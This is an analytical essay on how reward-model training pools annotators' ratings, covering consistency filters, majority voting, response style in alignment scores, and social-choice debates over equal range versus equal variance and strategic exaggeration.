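Developers often try to improve their data by removing annotators whose answers seem inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some answers do not reflect a preference at all. In PRISM, one person saw the chatbot answer "Hello" with the same friendly greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, another person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to nearly the same request in different words.

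Discarding such answers can change the overall result. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme such as privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Keeping only consistent annotators therefore raises the average harm rating.

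The paper reports that filtering annotators by consistency changed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. According to its appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent annotators were kept, and for 11 when only the less consistent ones were kept. PluriHarms contains about 150 prompts, so the 18.6 per cent seems to combine both counts. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the verdict for about 11 per cent.

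A careful rater can still score low on this measure of consistency. Someone who thinks most questions about hacking are innocent but a few are dangerous will give widely varying ratings within that theme, with a fairly low average. Someone who condemns the whole theme will look more consistent and stricter, so a filter based on this measure would remove the person who makes finer distinctions.

Whether filtering harms reserved people depends on the rule. Suppose Ana and Ben each score the same answer twice, and their opinion of it changes by two units in between. With slopes of 10 and 4, Ana's score changes by 20 points and Ben's by 8. In one test, Ghafouri and colleagues count a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent, which would flag Ana but not Ben. Their measure of variation within themes doesn't depend on the slope, because the slope affects both parts of the ratio equally.

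Selecting annotators by Mishra and colleagues' separation measure would carry the opposite risk, since bunched scores produce more ties. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups, and suggest choosing from each group the raters who respond most to severity. This would preserve each group's numbers, but the chosen members would be those who agreed most with the experts or the crowd, so the group could lose the people who made its view distinctive.

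There is little evidence so far that consistency filters remove particular demographic groups. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether traits such as ethnicity, gender, age, education and politics predicted inconsistency in PluriHarms, ran a similar test in PRISM, and found that the traits explained almost none of it. The PluriHarms analysis covered only 97 people, so it may have missed small effects, and filters that check agreement with the majority could behave differently. The researchers also leave open whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

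### Being outvoted

A group can state its preferences clearly and forcefully and still be outvoted. Dong and colleagues show this with eight simulated users, each an existing reward model with different preferences. Depending on the user, the majority's choice matched the user's own between 33 and 93 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on the majority's choices failed to learn the preferences of the user at 33 per cent, but training a separate reward model for each user succeeded.

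Simulated users never hedge or waver, so mild expression did not contribute to this result. The example is also more extreme than the human data in the same study. Among five people who had compared many pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, each agreed with the majority's choice between 81 and 87 per cent of the time. Data from five people judging summaries can't show how often real minorities lose out on more divisive subjects.

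Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement between raters. About three people rated each answer, and about 85 per cent of the time they disagreed at least slightly.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

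Keeping every rating gives about three times as many training examples as keeping one per answer, which could explain part of its advantage over majority voting. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating, likely because one person's strong objection changes the average. If three people rate an answer's toxicity 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3.

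However, averaging gives emphatic people extra weight, so a group that is both small and reserved would do badly under either rule. Ali and colleagues measured only toxicity and did not report whose ratings the majority overruled, so their comparison doesn't show which groups gain from changing the rule.

Picking a single winner can also discard answers that most people accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot answers to questions where cultural, religious or regional background might matter. Three people saw each question and could accept any number of its three answers. For 85 of 107 questions (79 per cent), at least two of the three people accepted more than one answer.

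Chua and colleagues see this as a sign of several valid points of view. However, participants accepted 65 per cent of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of questions would still have had more than one answer with majority support. This result therefore shows that participants were easy to satisfy, and we can't infer that different groups supported different answers. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model, and a reward model can give two acceptable answers similar scores. They do cite 2021 research by Prabhakaran and colleagues, which found that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

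### Response style in evaluation

Differences in expression can also mislead researchers who check whether a finished chatbot serves every group. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten language models' answers to survey questions about values with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries, nearly all European. For each question, the alignment score is:

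alignment = 1 − (distance between the two answers) / (number of steps on the scale)

The researchers then average this over all questions. The score treats the gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" as a difference in values, although it may only be a difference in emphasis.

Ana and Ben felt exactly the same about six survey statements, but Ana answered 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 and Ben answered 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4. The table shows their alignment with two imaginary models.

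| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Model that always answers 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Model that answers 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The first model has no opinions, yet it appears to share Ben's values more than Ana's. The second appears to share Ana's.

Wightman and colleagues ran the same test on their real respondents, using an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint. Its alignment differed between social groups, which can only reflect how far each group's answers lay from the middle. They also found that Mistral Large and a version of Claude (they call it Opus 4.7 in one place and Opus 4.6 in another) often gave answers near the midpoint. These models had some of the highest overall alignment scores, perhaps partly because an answer near the midpoint is never very far from anyone's.

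The researchers conclude that response style does not explain their main results. The models were closer to people who were richer, better educated and less religious, and closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians by 0.09. The conclusion seems fair, because the midpoint model did not reproduce this overall pattern. But style could still account for part of the gap for some groups, so a developer who used such scores to decide which groups needed more influence might help those who answer emphatically.

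### How large are the differences between groups?

These results are mostly consistent with Raj's finding that demographic traits explained almost nothing about people's slopes and offsets in PRISM, once we measure the differences on the same scale. Ali and colleagues' largest effect on emotional awareness, a 44 per cent difference in odds, is about 0.2 standard deviations. If we picked one Black and one White participant at random, the Black participant would see more emotional awareness in an answer about 56 times in 100, ignoring ties. With equally large groups, a difference of this size explains only about 1 per cent of the variation between people, similar to the one link that held up in Raj's analysis.

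Small differences can still matter when developers pool thousands of judgments, just as small differences mattered in the national averages of conscientiousness. This may be why the models in Ali and colleagues' experiment differed measurably. The subject probably matters too, because their prompts concerned gender and Mishra and colleagues' images concerned harm. Groups differ more in their experience of gender and harm than in their experience of ordinary chatbot conversations.

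The PRISM result is more relevant to muted expression because it covers slopes. Ali and colleagues found that some groups gave higher ratings than others, which is a difference in offset or opinion. Neither result rules out differences between particular countries or languages.

The evidence shows that groups judge the same outputs somewhat differently, that a model changes when developers train it on one group's ratings instead of another's, and that voting can erase the preferences of a simulated minority. But no study appears to have pooled the judgments of real groups known to feel equally strongly and found that one group had less effect on the reward because its members expressed themselves more mildly.

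## Should every person's scale be given equal length?

Even a developer who knew every annotator's slope and offset would have to decide whether people who feel more strongly should have more influence. Economists and philosophers debated this long before reward models existed, because adding up people's satisfaction requires putting it on a common scale.

Suppose Ana and Ben score three options. This time Ana's scores are close together and Ben's are far apart. One way to give both scales the same length is to set each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1:

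rescaled score = (score − own lowest) / (own highest − own lowest)

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's score | 52 | 51 | 50 |
| Ben's score | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Sum | 62 | 101 | 140 |
| Ana, rescaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben, rescaled | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum, rescaled | 1 | 1 | 1 |

C has a much higher raw total than A, but their rescaled scores tie. If Ana really doesn't mind much which option wins, rescaling leads to a worse choice. Ben would gain 80 points from choosing C over A and Ana would lose 2, so picking one of the tied options at random would give an average total of 101 instead of 140. If Ana feels as strongly as Ben and only speaks mildly, her 2 points mean as much as his 80 and the tie is correct. Using raw sums would then give Ben his way whenever they disagreed.

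The tie would be correct only if Ana's slope were a fortieth of Ben's. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, nearly everyone's slope was within a fourfold range. Multiplying Ana's 2 points by four gives only 8, so C should still win easily. Equal ranges would therefore usually overcorrect a gap this large if the aim were to recover felt intensity. The better arguments for equal ranges are based on fairness, or on doubt that anyone can compare felt intensities at all.

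### Can we compare two people's satisfaction?

The economist Lionel Robbins thought that science could not establish comparisons between different people's satisfaction. Robbins (1932) was willing to assume that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction, because the assumption is convenient and he believed that modern societies built on any other are unstable. But he wrote that being told it was a fact "fills me with indignation". He added that even proof that a policy increased total satisfaction would not show that anyone ought to adopt it.

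Researchers could agree on how equal ranges would change a reward model and still disagree about whether to use them. Robbins gave a similar example, in which he imagined a committee made up of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would never agree on whether charging interest is moral, but they might agree on what happens when a state regulates interest rates.

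The methods for correcting annotators' scales partly support Robbins, since each assumes that something is the same for everyone. But some of these assumptions are better supported than others. For example, when Benjamin and colleagues corrected people's ratings of their own height, the ratings matched their actual height much more closely.

John Harsanyi, also an economist, argued that we compare people's satisfaction all the time and have to. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. It isn't enough to imagine ourselves in a friend's seat with our own taste in music. We have to estimate how someone with the friend's psychology would feel:

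U_i = V(A_i, R_i)

Here U_i is the satisfaction of person i, A_i is the person's situation, and R_i is a list of the personal characteristics that upbringing, genes and experience have produced. V is the psychological laws that turn A_i and R_i into satisfaction, which are the same for everybody.

Harsanyi admits that we know little about V and will often make mistakes, especially about people from very different cultures. Such mistakes are a serious concern for developers who pool judgments from many countries. But he argues that a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. His hardest case is a group of people who say they love an esoteric form of abstract art that he does not enjoy. He sees no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves, but he thinks few important decisions depend on such cases.

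Harsanyi's utilitarian view is that, if we can make these comparisons, we should add up everyone's satisfaction. Adding requires a common unit but not a common zero point, so differences in slope are the main concern. On this view, Ana should get more weight only to the extent that her scores understate her feelings.

Critics doubt that we can find the common unit by imagining other people's tastes. Gandjour argues that neither Harsanyi's model nor more recent ones allow us to compare the strength of different people's preferences. By imagining Ana's tastes in detail, we might learn that she would choose A, but not how her 2 points compare with Ben's 80.

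Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends comparing happiness between people. It draws on the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If getting A instead of C raised Ana's happiness by three perceptible steps, and getting C instead of A raised Ben's by thirty, Ben's preference would count ten times as much, however strongly each of them spoke. But somebody would have to count the steps, and people who notice finer changes in their own happiness would get more weight.

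### Giving everyone the same range

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to support adding up satisfaction. It assumes that each person, and the group as a whole, chooses consistently between gambles, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever at least one person does and nobody prefers the reverse. Under these assumptions, the group must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, the numbers that describe each person's choices between gambles.

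The theorem does not specify the weights. If we treat the scores in the example as utilities and give Ben a weight of 1, C wins as long as Ana's weight is below 40. All three options tie at 40, and A wins above it. There is also a dispute about what the sum means. In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) recount Amartya Sen's objection, later formalised by Weymark, that utilities derived from gambles need not measure how well off people are.

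*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) sets each person's weight by rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. In the example, this gives Ana 40 times Ben's weight.

Their method uses choices between gambles, not scores. Suppose we offer Ana either B for certain or a gamble that gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. If she finds the two equally good when p is 0.5, B gets a utility of 0.5. Since she never has to describe her feelings, a habit of mild wording can't reduce her influence. But she would give the same answer whether the difference between A and C was trivial to her or enormous, so the method can't be used to distinguish mild opinions from strong ones.

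Karni and Weymark justify equal ranges with a principle of impartiality. If two people disagree about a pair of options, nobody else cares, and both preferences are equally strong on the 0-to-1 scale, the group should be indifferent. Adding this principle to Harsanyi's assumptions leaves relative utilitarianism as the only possible rule. Karni and Weymark accept that it treats people as equally capable of well-being "even if they do not" have the same capacity. They call this an ethical judgment and quote Robbins in support.

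Dhillon's *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (1995) reaches the same rule without first assuming that people's utilities are comparable. It makes them comparable mainly through anonymity, the requirement that swapping two people's preferences must not change the group's ranking. This rules out giving Ana's preferences a different scale just because they are hers. There is some doubt about this argument because Tilman Börgers and Yan-Min Choo later found a counterexample to one of the results in Dhillon's 1998 version.

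Anonymity is easy to accept, but people with equal capacity for well-being can have different stakes in a question. If A, B and C are three answers about a drug that Ben takes and Ana doesn't, Ben has more at stake even if both are equally capable of happiness.

### Using only rankings

Another response is to ignore intensity and use only the order in which people rank the options. This ordinal view goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow's work around 1950. Arrow required that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ana prefers A to B to C and Ben prefers the reverse, so every pair of options ties. Lowering Ben's score for C from 90 to 51 would not change this result.

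Rankings are attractive for annotation because stretching or shifting a person's rating scale doesn't change their ranking. But Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences and order each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair, unless it lets one person dictate the result.

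Majority voting can produce a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Suppose 40 annotators rank the options C, B, A, 30 rank them A, C, B, and 30 rank them B, A, C. Then B beats A by 70 votes to 30, C beats B by 70 to 30, and A beats C by 60 to 40.

Dhillon and Mertens avoid Arrow's result mainly by dropping the requirement that the group ignore intensity. They open with a quotation about the drawback of doing so. To know that one person's preference for x over y is stronger than another's for y over x, we have to see how both compare x and y with other options. Any method that infers intensity this way therefore depends on which other options are on the list.

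### Equal range or equal variance?

The main alternative to equal ranges is to standardise each person's scores so that everyone's have the same variance. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) compares the two. It mostly concerns how to weigh moral theories against each other, but the mathematics is the same for people.

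They judge methods by whether each person or theory gets an "equal say". Their first argument treats each person's three scores as a point in three-dimensional space. Someone who didn't care at all would give three equal scores, and so have no say. Ana's scores are 1.4 units from the nearest such point, and Ben's are 57. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving everyone equal variance puts them all equally far from having no say. However, if we measure distance by the largest change in any single score, the same argument supports equal ranges.

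Their second argument is based on how much a small increase in someone's weight would improve the group's decisions by that person's own standards. Under certain assumptions about what other people want, this benefit is the same for everyone only if everyone's scale has the same variance. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, and not how much the person cares about the change, the best method is a third one that equalises the average gap between pairs of options. The authors tentatively prefer equal variance because both arguments support it in what they consider the most natural form.

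They also object that equal ranges depend only on the best and worst options. In their example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent confident that lying is always absolutely wrong. On the utilitarian theory, the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. With equal ranges, a single lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as those ten billion lives are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

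Suppose one annotator gives five answers 100 and five answers 0, while another gives one answer 100, one 0, and the other eight either 45 or 55. Their ranges are already equal, so rescaling to equal range changes nothing, and the first annotator has far more influence over most pairs of answers. Rescaling to equal variance makes the second annotator's gaps about 2.2 times as large relative to the first's. This is fair if the second annotator cares about the smaller differences, but it exaggerates them if only the two extreme answers matter.

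In the original example, equal range and equal variance both give a three-way tie. The next table adds a fourth option, D, which has the lowest total in every row under both methods. Ana's and Ben's scores for A, B and C stay the same, so C always has the highest raw sum.

| Scores for D | Equal range: totals for A, B, C | Equal variance: totals for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| D not on the list | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
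| Ana 12, Ben 50 | 1.00, 1.48, 1.95 | −0.78, 0.58, 1.93 |
| Ana 50, Ben 50 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.09, 0.30, 0.51 |
| Ana 50, Ben 0 | 1.11, 1.06, 1.00 | 0.74, 0.65, 0.57 |

An option that nobody would choose can therefore change which option wins. If Ana strongly dislikes D, her range grows, so her preference for A over C counts for less after rescaling, and C wins under both methods. If Ben is the one who strongly dislikes D, A wins. When D lies within both people's ranges, it does not change the equal-range result, but it breaks the tie under equal variance.

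Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. Ana's score of 12 shows that she is willing to give low scores, which is evidence that she has no strong preference among A, B and C. But whoever writes the list can also change the result by adding bad options that only one person minds.

The dependence is greatest when each list contains only two options. Equal range then gives each person's preferred option 1 and the other 0, which amounts to a simple vote and can produce the same circular majorities. Equal variance also reduces to a vote. Since annotators often compare only two outputs at a time, rescaling each comparison separately would discard all information about intensity.

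Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to rescale each person once, across all the options they might face. This allows for someone who cares a great deal about medical errors and very little about the wording of a letter. It is harder to apply, because we rarely know how a person would rate every option. A developer could use all the outputs an annotator has scored, but an annotator who happened to get dull ones would appear to have mild preferences, and rescaling would exaggerate those preferences.

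Equalising scales can also be a deliberate way to limit each person's influence, however strongly they feel. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the "utility monster", a philosopher's example of someone whose preferences are so strong that they would always get their way. Limiting such a person's influence seems fair, but the same limit applies to the poorer students in the Pell Grant example. If the only question is whether to show information about the grant, equal ranges give each student one vote, so the poorer students lose because they are a minority, no matter how much they would gain from seeing it.

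### When exaggeration pays

If emphasis adds weight, people have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Ana knows that Ben will score options A, B and C at 10, 50 and 90, and she reports 100, 0 and 0 instead of 52, 51 and 50. The totals become 110, 50 and 90, so A wins instead of C. If Ben responds with 0, 0 and 100, A and C tie at 100, and B, the compromise, gets 0. Once both exaggerate as much as they can, their scores show only which option each person likes most.

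Equal ranges remove the simplest form of exaggeration. Ana gains nothing by reporting 100, 50 and 0, because these scores and her honest ones both become 1, 0.5 and 0 after rescaling. But she can still gain by lying about the middle option. Suppose Carla joins them, with rescaled scores of 0 for A, 0.7 for B and 1 for C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if everyone is honest | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
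| Total if Ana claims to like B as much as A | 1 | 2.2 | 2 |

By exaggerating how much she likes B, Ana gets her second choice instead of her last.

Equal variance also lets someone gain influence over one particular contest by pretending to be indifferent about everything else, which lowers their standard deviation and so magnifies the remaining gap. With 50 options, an annotator whose honest scores are evenly spaced has a gap of about 3.4 standard deviations between best and worst. The same annotator can increase that gap to 10 standard deviations by scoring one option high, one low and the other 48 exactly halfway between. Under equal ranges, the gap between two options can never exceed 1. Equal range therefore protects better against this tactic, though equal variance handles unusual patterns of honest opinion better.

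People can also vote strategically when they give only rankings, but this may do some good. Lehtinen (2015), in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory*, argues that strategic voting lets voters express how strongly they feel and is typically beneficial. A voter who likes a compromise almost as much as their favourite will readily switch to it to keep out something worse, while a voter who finds the compromise nearly as bad as the worse option has less reason to switch. The votes then reflect some of the intensity that a ranking leaves out.

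This benefit depends on voters having some idea of what others will do. Annotators who work alone usually don't know how others will judge the same outputs, and people paid by the task may not care which output wins. Exaggeration is more likely when a chatbot's users know that their feedback will change how it behaves.

### Positions taken in work on AI feedback

Researchers who train models on human feedback disagree on this question, often without presenting it as an ethical choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues use average utility as their standard, as Harsanyi would. Whitfill and Slocum divide the amounts each annotator would pay by the standard deviation of that person's amounts, which gives everyone equal variance. Pooling annotators' choices between two outputs gives a result partway from a vote to a sum of intensities.

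Freedman openly favors the ordinal approach and argues that developers should combine preferences by an explicit rule that people can inspect and dispute. In her system, each member of a "jury" is a reward model fitted to one person's choices. The jurors score several possible answers, and the system converts each juror's scores into a ranking before they vote. A juror fitted to someone who chose very consistently may give widely spaced scores, but the ranking keeps that spacing from giving the juror more influence.

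Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of those votes to the juror's next choice. She chose it because language models tend to write clusters of similar answers, and under this rule a near-copy of an existing answer does not change the outcome. The Borda count, which ordinary reward models roughly follow, lacks this protection.

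Freedman's system gives a reserved person as much influence as an emphatic one, but it also gives someone who barely cares as much influence as someone with a lot at stake. Developers can replace the voting rule without retraining the jurors. They could add up rescaled scores instead, but they would then have to decide which answers to include when measuring each juror's range.
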